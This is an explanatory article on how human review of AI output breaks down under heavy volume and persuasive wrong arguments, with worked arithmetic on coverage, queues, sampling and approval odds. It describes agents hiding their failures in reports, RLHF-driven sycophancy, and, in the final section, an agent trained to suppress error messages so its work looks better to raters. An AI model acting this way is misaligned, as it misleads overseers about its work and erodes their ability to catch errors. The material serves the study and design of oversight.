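# Human review of AI-generated content: why it fails at high volume and against persuasive wrong arguments

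## What human review of AI output is and what it is meant to catch

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system produces, usually before anyone relies on it and sometimes afterwards. The output can be a paragraph, a piece of code, a diagnosis, a mathematical proof, or a command that a software agent proposes to run. A reviewer is anyone who does this checking, and their job is to stop or repair the outputs that are wrong and leave the sound ones alone.

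Organisations rely on review partly because testing before release leaves gaps. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little direction, are flexible by design. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. The law also requires oversight for some uses, notably under the European Union's AI Act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. They measure its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers it unlikely that merely including a human will prevent wrongful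 outcomes.

The errors that reviewers are meant to catch include inaccuracies, such as hallucinations (invented content that a system presents as fact), and unfair decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) observe in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count unfair decisions as errors. Agents can also do damage directly. Mitchell and colleagues list silent file deletions, data leaks and unauthorised payments, along with reports that hide an agent's failures, so a reviewer may have to check both the agent's work and its report of that work.

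### Five jobs under one name

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for all this, but it is too broad. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent accidents. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human had to authorise a consequential action. In machine learning, the human provided labels and corrections that trained the model. The user of a modern agent may have all three roles at once.

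Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test, which is whether the output takes effect if the person does nothing. They reserve "in the loop" for a person whose action is required, and use "on the loop" for one who can divert a process that otherwise runs without them. The difference matters when attention lapses, because work stops if a reviewer in the loop walks away, while everything goes through if a reviewer on the loop does. A mandatory sign-off still puts the reviewer in the loop however routine it becomes, but it guarantees only that someone approved the output.

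Reviewers in these arrangements do at least five different jobs. Raters who grade answers for training see a prompt and one or more answers, and they give a score or pick the better answer. They cannot correct the answers, but their ratings influence what the model will tend to produce later.

A person who approves an agent's actions sees one proposed step, such as a command that would delete a folder, often with a short explanation. The reviewer's options depend on the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a software framework, LangChain, that lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a step. It also describes an OpenAI agent, Operator, that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The reasoning behind a step is harder to examine. According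 to Mitchell and colleagues, it can be impossible in practice to determine even why an agent chose a particular tool.

Automated checks are already taking over part of human review. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

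Editing a draft gives the reviewer the most power, because they can see the whole text or program and change any line. But the editor is often the person who asked for the draft and wants to be finished with it.

Someone who signs off on advice normally has the evidence as well as the recommendation. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist reads the same scan before deciding. Baum and Laux ask whether the radiologist in cases like this one forms her view of the scan independently or through the tool's markings. Her signature is required either way, but she is an independent check only if she forms her own view.

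An auditor reviews finished cases, often a sample of them, after the outputs have taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examined this kind of periodic review in a three-month study of oversight in less critical tasks. The auditor is usually too late to change the individual case but can have the system retrained, restricted or switched off. A review is an audit if the output has already taken effect, however long the delay. If an organisation holds a week's decisions until someone has read them, that person is not an auditor, because they can still stop any of the decisions.

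Within a single scheme, human review can shift from checking AI output before it takes effect to auditing it afterwards. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for existing medications. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system prescribes on its own, then review a random sample of about 10%. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Under both accounts, once review becomes retrospective, a bad renewal that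 the system fails to flag reaches the pharmacy before any doctor sees it.

### Review as a detection task

All five jobs require a person to tell wrong outputs from right ones on imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory is a standard psychological tool for such tasks, and Langer and colleagues apply it to AI oversight. It starts from four possible outcomes. Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones and refuses 10% of the right ones.

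| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer refuses or changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 20 (false acceptance) | 30 (error caught) | 50 |
| Output is right | 855 (correct acceptance) | 95 (false rejection) | 950 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, here 5%. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches among those she looks at, here 30 of 50, or 60%. A false acceptance is a wrong output that she approves, and a false rejection is a correct output that she rejects or spoils. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a person looks at, which is 100% in the table. If she had time for only 200 outputs, chosen at random, she could expect to see 10 wrong ones and catch 6. The other 44 errors would then go out, even though her detection rate had not changed.

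Her review reduces the error rate from 5% of what the system produces to about 2.3% of what she accepts. But she also refuses 125 outputs, roughly three quarters of which were fine. Neither effect is visible in her overall accuracy. She makes the right call 885 times in 1,000, or 88.5%, while someone who approved everything unread would score 95%.

Accuracy misleads here because it mixes two things, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains: how well a judge can tell the cases apart, and how cautious the judge is. Signal detection theory separates them. Write $H$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-rejection rate, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Then

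$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a reviewer can tell right from wrong. The criterion, $c$, measures the reviewer's leaning, and a positive value means that she leans towards acceptance. In the example, $d'$ is about 1.53 and $c$ is about 0.51. If the same reviewer became neutral, with $c$ at zero and $d'$ unchanged, she would catch about 39 errors instead of 30, but she would also reject about 210 good outputs instead of 95. She would catch more errors because she was more suspicious, without being any better at judging the outputs. A test that scored only corrections would reward that suspicion, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on the design of work-sample tests, counts both the errors that a candidate corrects and the true statements that the candidate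 wrongly changes.

Labels differ between studies, and "false alarm" can refer to opposite mistakes. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, it means a true statement that the reviewer changes. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts accepting correct advice as a hit, it means wrong advice that the person accepts.

### How raters' mistakes become training signals

A false acceptance does the most lasting damage when the reviewer is grading answers for training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for adjusting language models after their initial training. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure rewards answers that raters approve of, so it favours true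 answers only insofar as raters recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes positive human feedback as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, subject to human error and bias. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. One known result is sycophancy, or pandering to the user. The report gives the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that the syllable count is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a similar loop could form around agents if developers treated tired users' approvals as evidence of success, but they give no data showing that this has happened.

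### Volume and persuasion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. It predates current AI. Bengio and colleagues cite research from aviation and task monitoring in which people missed problems that a system failed to flag and also acted on its incorrect advice. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, most of them harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The contrast suggests that people approve the prompts by reflex, but it doesn't prove it, because most commands are probably safe. If 3% of them were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate is weak evidence of inattention unless we know what share of the commands are dangerous.

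Review fails because of volume when output arrives faster than people can read it carefully. Reviewers then either skip some of it or spend less time on each item and miss more of the errors. Review fails because of persuasion when a wrong output comes with an argument that the reviewer cannot fault, even after reading every word. Gaube and colleagues write that successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. High volume mostly keeps reviewers from noticing the information, while persuasive arguments keep them from interpreting it correctly.

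High volume and persuasive wrong arguments need different solutions. More reviewers or a slower system will solve a volume problem, though both have drawbacks. But a reviewer who cannot find the flaw in an argument after ten minutes may not find it after an hour either. Extra time still helps if she can use it to test the conclusion another way, for instance by running the code or asking a specialist.

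Which failure occurs also depends on the reader. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model's answer on whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Judging that answer takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor needs time to check it closely. A layperson can therefore be persuaded by a wrong answer, and a doctor with forty such answers to review in one morning won't have time to check them all properly. Time pressure can also make readers easier to persuade. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and a hurried reader has more reason to rely on such signs.

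### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what must follow from assumptions about, for example, reading speed or how hard an argument is to refute, but not how often those assumptions hold for working reviewers.

Experimenters can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors, whereas in ordinary work nobody can count the errors that everybody missed. The weak point of these experiments is realism. Anthropic's study put one dangerous command in front of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had none of their own code at stake. Experiments on persuasion also start from a known right answer and vary the argument for a wrong one. They can isolate the argument's effect, but their results transfer poorly to experts who could look things up, unless participants can do so too.

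Workplace trials measure whether the finished work improves, which is what employers and patients care about. But when the result is disappointing, the trial may not show whether reviewers missed errors, made good outputs worse or lost time.

Usage records cover real work on a large scale and show what people did, but not whether they were right. Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated check in real sessions. It used only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade the harm. Those figures don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions, and people who keep manual approval may differ from those who don't. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product.

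A reviewer's agreement with a machine is weaker evidence of the machine's accuracy than it looks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system generally matched physicians' judgement in a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. That result could come from a good system or from doctors deferring to a mediocre one, which is a reason to wait for the independent review that the state has begun.

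Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but not how frequently. Interviews reveal workload, incentives and habits that logs do not record, though people cannot describe errors they never noticed. Studies of oversight rules compare what organisations must do with what reviewers have the time and authority to do, but compliance alone does not show whether reviewers catch errors. Tests of remedies come closest to practical advice, provided they report false rejections as well as the detection rate. Without both figures, a method that only makes reviewers more suspicious will appear to make them more accurate.

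## The arithmetic of reviewing more output than people can read

Multiplication is enough to describe how review fails under high volume. Let $N$ be the number of outputs a day, $e$ the base rate of errors, $s$ the coverage and $d$ the detection rate. The system produces $N \times e$ errors. Reviewers who pick outputs at random see a share $s$ of those errors and catch a share $d$ of the ones they see, so

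$$\text{escaped errors} = N \times e \times (1 - s \times d).$$

The share of errors that review stops is coverage (the share of output that reviewers read) multiplied by detection (the share of errors they catch in what they read), so a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. Reviewers who read 10% of the output and catch 90% of the errors in it stop only 9% of all errors.

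### Twenty reviewers and 10,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong, and 20 reviewers have 400 minutes each to check them. That makes 200 errors a day and 8,000 minutes of review time. If a careful check takes 4 minutes, the team reads 2,000 outputs, or 20%. If careful checks catch 70% of errors, the team catches 28 of the 40 errors in the outputs it reads, and the other 172 errors go out.

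If a manager insists that a person look at every output, each one gets 48 seconds. If the detection rate falls to 14% at that speed, the team again catches 28 errors. The organisation can truthfully report 100% human review, but its customers are no safer. Spending 4 minutes on every output would take 100 reviewers, who would still miss 60 errors.

| | Coverage | Assumed detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
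|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 4 minutes an item | 20% | 70% | 28 | 172 |
| 20 reviewers, 48 seconds an item | 100% | 14% | 28 | 172 |
| 100 reviewers, 4 minutes an item | 100% | 70% | 140 | 60 |

The detection rates are assumptions, and the first two rows tie only because the example assumes that detection is proportional to time. A 48-second check is a fifth as long as a 4-minute check, so it catches 14% of errors instead of 70%. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) assumes instead that reviewers find the easiest errors first and that each further minute adds less. If its curve passes through 70% at 4 minutes, and review could eventually find every error, a 48-second check catches about 21%. Skimming everything would then catch 43 errors, more than careful sampling would. But if a reviewer needs the first minute to understand what an output is about, skimming catches almost nothing.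 A manager can't choose sensibly between the two without knowing how detection rises with time for that kind of output. The formula also leaves out the fall in detection over a long session.

One result holds whatever the shape of the curve. Once reviewers are fully occupied, the number of errors they catch no longer depends on volume. With $M$ minutes available and $t$ minutes per check, coverage is $M/(Nt)$, and the number caught is

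$$N \times e \times \frac{M}{Nt} \times d = \frac{e \times M \times d}{t}.$$

The number of errors caught does not depend on $N$. If output doubles to 20,000 a day, the careful reviewers still catch 28 errors, while the number that escape rises from 172 to 372. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors they observe, but here the daily count of observed errors would not change.

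### What happens when the work has to wait

In the example, outputs that nobody has read still take effect. If the organisation instead holds each output until somebody approves it, a backlog forms. At 4 minutes an item, the team reviews 2,000 outputs a day and the other 8,000 join the backlog. After ten working days, 80,000 outputs are waiting, which is forty days' work. The backlog keeps growing as long as outputs arrive faster than the team can review them.

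Delays become serious well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewing team as a single queue in which tasks arrive at random. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times m,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work uses up, $m$ is the average time a task takes, and $c^2$ measures how much that time varies. The first factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, because a team with little slack cannot catch up after a busy morning.

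Variation in task time also affects the wait, so AI can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the queue. In the paper's illustration, a task done by hand takes about an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and returns later as rework. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the variation rises sharply. With one new task every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour. If a team is already overloaded, AI drafts can end the overload only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, however quickly the drafts are produced.

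A queue can also be stable and still too slow. If a payment can be reversed for ten minutes and a reviewer gets to it after twenty, the review comes too late. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait with the period in which an action can still be undone. It requires the system to treat an action as denied if no reviewer can reach it in time.

An overloaded team can check fewer outputs, check them faster, or hire. Fewer and faster checks tend to come about without anyone deciding on them. Bartolucci and Vivo imagine a reviewer who glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and reads it properly only if that chance exceeds

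$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of keeping the rest of the queue waiting, $\kappa$ is how quickly review finds errors, and $K$ is the loss from an error that escapes. Congestion raises $\theta$ and therefore the threshold. In one of their examples risky drafts become more common, the queue fills up, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong now goes through unread. The reviewer in this model is neither lazy nor biased, and the result does not depend on people making less effort when the AI is usually right.

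Some evidence on the effects of faster review comes from patent offices. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

Hiring can prevent overload if reviewing capacity grows by the same percentage as the work. If the total review time that submissions require grows by 30% a year, Naito calculates that doubling an otherwise fixed workforce postpones overload by 2.6 years, and even permanently cutting the work by 95% postpones it by only 11.4 years. The mathematics is elementary, as Naito acknowledges, and the conclusion depends on the growth continuing.

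### What a clean sample proves

Checking only some outputs is less risky if the organisation picks them at random, because it can then estimate the error rate for all of them. If reviewers find 28 errors in a random sample of 2,000 from 10,000 outputs and know that they catch 70% of errors, they can estimate that 40 of the sampled outputs, and so 2% of all outputs, are wrong. The errors in the other 8,000 outputs remain, but the organisation can use the estimate to decide whether to keep using the system.

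Sampling is much less informative about rare disasters. If a catastrophic error occurs at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $\exp(-np)$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ clean checks, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore near $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where regulatory guidance calls for it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, uses it to plan tests: supporting a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage.

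Ruling out a 1-in-100,000 disaster takes about 300,000 clean checks. The team of 20 would need 150 working days for that, during which the system would produce 1.5 million outputs. If disasters occurred at a rate of 1 in 100,000, those outputs would include about 15, 12 of them among outputs that nobody read.

Even then, the bound holds only if reviewers recognise every disaster they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical side effects, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The 300,000 checks needed would rise to about 430,000 if reviewers detected 70% of disasters, and to more than 2 million if they detected 14%.

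A sample also predicts future errors only if future output resembles it. Random selection copes with errors that cluster within the sampled batch, but it cannot allow for next month's model update or a new group of users. Repeated attempts raise a further difficulty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests in which an AI agent tries each stage of a dangerous task separately and fails every time. If there are four stages with ten failures at each, and every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

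Multiplying the chances of getting past each stage can give the wrong answer if the stages share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two stages. If the two chances are independent, it gets past both on the first try once in 10,000 times. If both stages fail for the same reason, such as someone leaving a safeguard switched off, it gets past both once in 100 times. Testing each stage separately would show a 1% pass rate in either case.

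### Why checking may stay expensive

Several papers from 2026 argue that the shortage of reviewers will last, because AI makes output much easier to produce without making it comparably easier to check.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) applies the argument to research. Writing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and a lot of time, which kept much unreliable work from reaching reviewers. AI removes much of that effort. A paper's writer works out the structure of its argument once, if at all, while every reader who wants to verify the argument must reconstruct that structure from the prose. Peer review is sustainable only while the effort needed to check a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the research community can supply.

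When checking is the expensive step, cheaper generation hardly helps. If a draft costs one cent and a check costs $10, a budget of $10,010 buys 1,000 checked drafts, and making the drafts free adds only one more. More generally, *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, states that when verification costs far more than generation, the pace of discovery is set by how fast people can verify candidates.

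Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

$$c_H = w \times \frac{t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the cost of an expert's time, $t$ is how long it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to prove itself. Experience speeds up checking, though experienced people also cost more. The model therefore contains a class of tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Firms have a reason to automate them anyway, since they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. The paper also notes that the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images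 and short pieces of code, were ones whose results people could check in seconds.

This is a theoretical model, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as when an automated test replaces reading the code, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. They use "verification" only for checks that still need a person, so the model cannot show how much of that work remains in any particular field. Where a machine can establish correctness, as with a mathematical proof written in a formal language, the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of producing, so Naito excludes such fields from the capacity argument. Ma wants to move other research partway in this direction by having authors record their claims, evidence and assumptions as a linked graph, which readers could inspect piece by piece.

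Using one AI system to check another would also reduce the human work of verification, but Catalini and colleagues object that the two systems may miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through, and the second approval makes people more confident without catching anything more.

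### Capping output at what people can review

An organisation that cannot expand review enough could generate only as many outputs as its reviewers can read. In the worked case, it would generate 2,000 outputs a day instead of 10,000. Forty would be wrong, the reviewers would catch 28, and 12 would get through instead of 172. The organisation would also give up 8,000 outputs a day, 7,840 of which would have been right.

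*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, March 2026) proposes hard limits on daily caseloads, a ban on approving cases in batches, and ceilings on how widely organisations adopt AI. It predicts that autonomous use of AI will shrink in some fields as AI becomes more capable. The argument covers only fields where mistakes do great damage and no mechanical test of correctness exists.

*Flow-by-Flow*, which appeared later in the year, is more modest. It presents a cap as a way to gain time and focuses on institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and journals. The institution fixes the hours its reviewers spend on review and limits how many items each verified person may submit, much as the preprint server arXiv now allows two submissions a month. Unusually long or complex items go through a slower route that takes more of the submitter's time. Software measures complexity by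 counting features such as pages, patent claims and references. It doesn't judge the content, because someone would then have to check its judgements.

The cap keeps reviewers from being rushed but doesn't guarantee that applicants get an answer. If demand keeps growing, either the backlog or the share of work turned away must grow too. In Naito's simulation, the scheme delays overload from year 5 to year 8 in the median run. By year 10, half of the demand is beyond capacity, compared with 82% under better-resourced review alone. The inputs are assumed ranges, and the scheme has no advantage in most runs if applicants learn to get round the complexity score within about six years. Naito concedes that they might learn in one or two, and therefore treats the limit on submissions as the sturdier part of the design. Delays also hurt applicants with few resources most, while rich ones can pay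 other people to wait for them.

A company that runs its own agents has an easier job because it controls the source of the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking signs of strain, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. Sending less work to reviewers can also be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires while deciding whether to approve coding agents' actions, finds that safety peaks when fewer than all actions are escalated.

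Voluntary caps on output are hard to sustain because a company that limits its system loses business to rivals that don't. Catalini and colleagues would use liability law to make firms pay for the harm that unverified output causes. Each firm would then decide whether to check more or produce less.

### Alternatives to reading everything

Critics of caps can reply that factories don't inspect every item either. Inspectors commonly test a sample from each batch and reject the batch if too many items fail. This works especially well when defects share a cause. Suppose the reviewers trace one of the 28 errors they found to an outdated price list that caused half of the day's 200 errors. Correcting the list removes 100 errors, including the ones nobody has read. But if the 200 errors are unrelated, finding one does little to help reviewers find the others. Factory inspection also relies on defects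 that an inspector can recognise, a process steady enough for today's sample to describe tomorrow's batch, and a defect rate that customers will tolerate. A drafting assistant that makes small, repetitive mistakes may meet those conditions, but an agent that might delete a company's records does not, because even one such failure would be unacceptable.

Risk-based selection sends reviewers where errors are most likely or most harmful. Suppose the 20% of outputs that a warning signal ranks as riskiest contain 60% of the errors. The same 20 reviewers, reading only those outputs, would see 120 errors instead of 40 and catch 84 instead of 28, three times as many. This works only if something visible before the check distinguishes risky outputs from safe ones. If the system makes its worst mistakes on cases that look routine, and only 5% of errors fall in the flagged group, the reviewers catch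 7, fewer than the 28 they would expect to catch by choosing at random. Reid and colleagues reduce this dependence on prediction by also selecting on consequences. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person, regardless of the system's confidence.

An organisation can test a rule for selecting which answers to review before relying on it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot. The organisation sets a limit on the error rate among answers released without review, for example 1%, and a limit on the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. Among the rules that meet these limits, it adopts the one that releases the most answers without review. The guarantee depends on the experts grading correctly and on later work resembling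 the pilot. It also limits only the average error rate, so the permitted 1% could include the most serious errors.

Better models lower $e$, so fewer errors escape if volume stays the same, but volume may grow. Naito gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. The result is worse with fixed staff. In the worked case, 30,000 outputs with a 1% error rate contain 300 errors. The careful reviewers now catch only 14, because they read the same number of outputs and fewer of those are wrong, so 286 errors escape instead of 172. Better models reduce the total number of errors only if the error rate falls faster than volume grows.

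Whether the total number of failures is the right measure depends on what the additional output replaces. Naito argues that in high-loss fields, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. That standard is reasonable for patents or papers that nobody would otherwise have written. For prescription renewals that a doctor would otherwise have handled, the fair comparison is with the doctor's own error rate, and a system that lets more errors through in total could still leave patients better off.

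## Why a wrong argument can be easier to make than to refute

People who trust careful reading to catch wrong answers usually reason that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For some kinds of output, it is far easier.

### Where checking is easier than producing

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find those primes. But if an AI system offered two numbers as the factors, a laptop could check them by multiplying them in a fraction of a second. The reviewer wouldn't need to trust the system or understand its method. A program can likewise check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

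Reviewers have no simple test for most AI output. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's interest rates until next year. Until then, a reviewer can examine only the reasoning, which may be sound even if the forecast turns out wrong. A claim about a source takes one sentence to write, but a reviewer who hasn't read the source may need half an hour to find it and check the claim. At that rate, a memo with 40 such claims would take her 20 hours. In a long informal argument, she has to judge each step and whether the steps together support the conclusion, and she has no set way to know when she has finished.

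A wrong argument can also be easier to make than to refute when refuting it requires a search that making it doesn't. Suppose a program's author wrongly claims that it never crashes. He can say this without testing the program. A single input that crashes it would prove him wrong, but the reviewer has to find that input among all the possible ones.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right, and that reviewers accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they accept 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the system then argues more persuasively and reviewers accept 60% of the wrong answers, they accept 12 wrong ones and the share rises to 14.3%, even though the system makes no more mistakes.

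Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If reviewers accept a share $a_W$ of wrong answers and a share $a_R$ of right ones, then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{a_W}{a_R}.$$

In the example, there is one wrong answer for every four right ones. Among approved answers, there is one wrong answer for every 12 right ones if reviewers accept 30% of wrong answers, and one for every six if they accept 60%. If reviewers accepted wrong answers as often as right ones, an approved answer would be no more likely to be right than an unreviewed one. Persuasive writing may also get more right answers accepted, but reviewers already accept 90% of those, so it can raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers much more.

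Telling reviewers to be stricter doesn't restore their sensitivity, $d'$, which has fallen from about 1.8 to 1.0. They could again accept only 30% of wrong answers, but they would then have to reject about 31% of right answers instead of 10%.

### Asking again until someone approves

Retries weaken review even if no single answer is especially persuasive. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, so all its attempts are wrong, and each has an independent 30% chance of being accepted. The chance that a reviewer approves at least one of ten attempts is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. Even a reviewer who accepts 5% of wrong answers would approve at least one of the ten about 40% of the time.

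Suppose the model is always right on 80 of 100 problems and always wrong on the other 20. With one attempt at each, 7.7% of accepted answers are wrong, as before. If users resubmit rejected problems, up to ten attempts each, reviewers accept right answers to all 80 solvable problems and wrong answers to about 19 of the others. Then 19.5% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% if nobody reviewed them.

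| Attempt on which reviewers accept | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Second | 7.2 | 4.2 | 37% |
| Third | 0.7 | 2.9 | 80% |

An answer that passes review on the third attempt is probably wrong, but a reviewer can account for this only if she knows about the two earlier rejections. An organisation can show her the review history or limit the number of attempts.

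The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is most plausible when a different reviewer sees each one. A reviewer who remembers why she rejected an answer may be harder to fool the next time. But if she explains her objection, a model that can't solve the problem may still remove the sign that its answer was wrong. Retries are useful when the model can sometimes find the right answer, but the person requesting them often doesn't know whether it can.

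### When raters see only part of what happened

RLHF performs a similar selection across far more answers, strengthening whatever raters approve of. Raters who grade an agent's work often see a log or report of it rather than everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training rewards in that case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

Let $s$ be everything that happened in one run, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part that she sees. She has to guess the rest. Let $B(s' \mid O(s))$ be the probability she gives to a possible history $s'$ after seeing $O(s)$. The run then looks as good to her as the average value of the histories she considers possible:

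$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s').$$

Standard RLHF treats a reviewer's ratings as if she had seen everything. Given enough ratings, it therefore trains the model to maximise how good the work looks to her ($G_{\text{obs}}$) instead of how good it is ($G$). The average gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ equals the average amount by which she overestimates runs minus the average amount by which she underestimates them.

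The main theorem follows from this identity. It covers cases where the behaviour that RLHF favours looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour but is worse. The gap between how good the work looks and how good it is has then grown, which can happen only if the rater overestimates more, underestimates less, or both. At least one of two failures must therefore occur. Lang and colleagues call the failure deceptive inflation when she overestimates more and the work looks better as a result, and overjustification when she underestimates less but the work itself has got worse.

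Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 5 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user carries on without knowing anything is wrong. Not trying is worth 0. Attempting the installation is then worth 1 on average if the agent shows errors and 0 if it hides them.

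The rater can tell when the agent succeeds, but when it hides a failure, she sees only a log that doesn't mention the package. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The blank log then looks to her like a loss of 1. On average, hiding errors appears to be worth 2 and showing them only 1, so training teaches the agent to hide them. Showing errors would look better to her only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 60%.

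Making raters more suspicious doesn't always help, because it can lead to overjustification, where the agent does worse work in order to look better. Suppose a different package always installs correctly but leaves no message. A quiet installation is worth 5. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation succeeded, but the log annoys the user, which lowers the value to 4. A suspicious rater who thinks there is only a 50% chance that silence means success values the quiet installation at 2.5, so training favours the long log, which also gives reviewers more to read.

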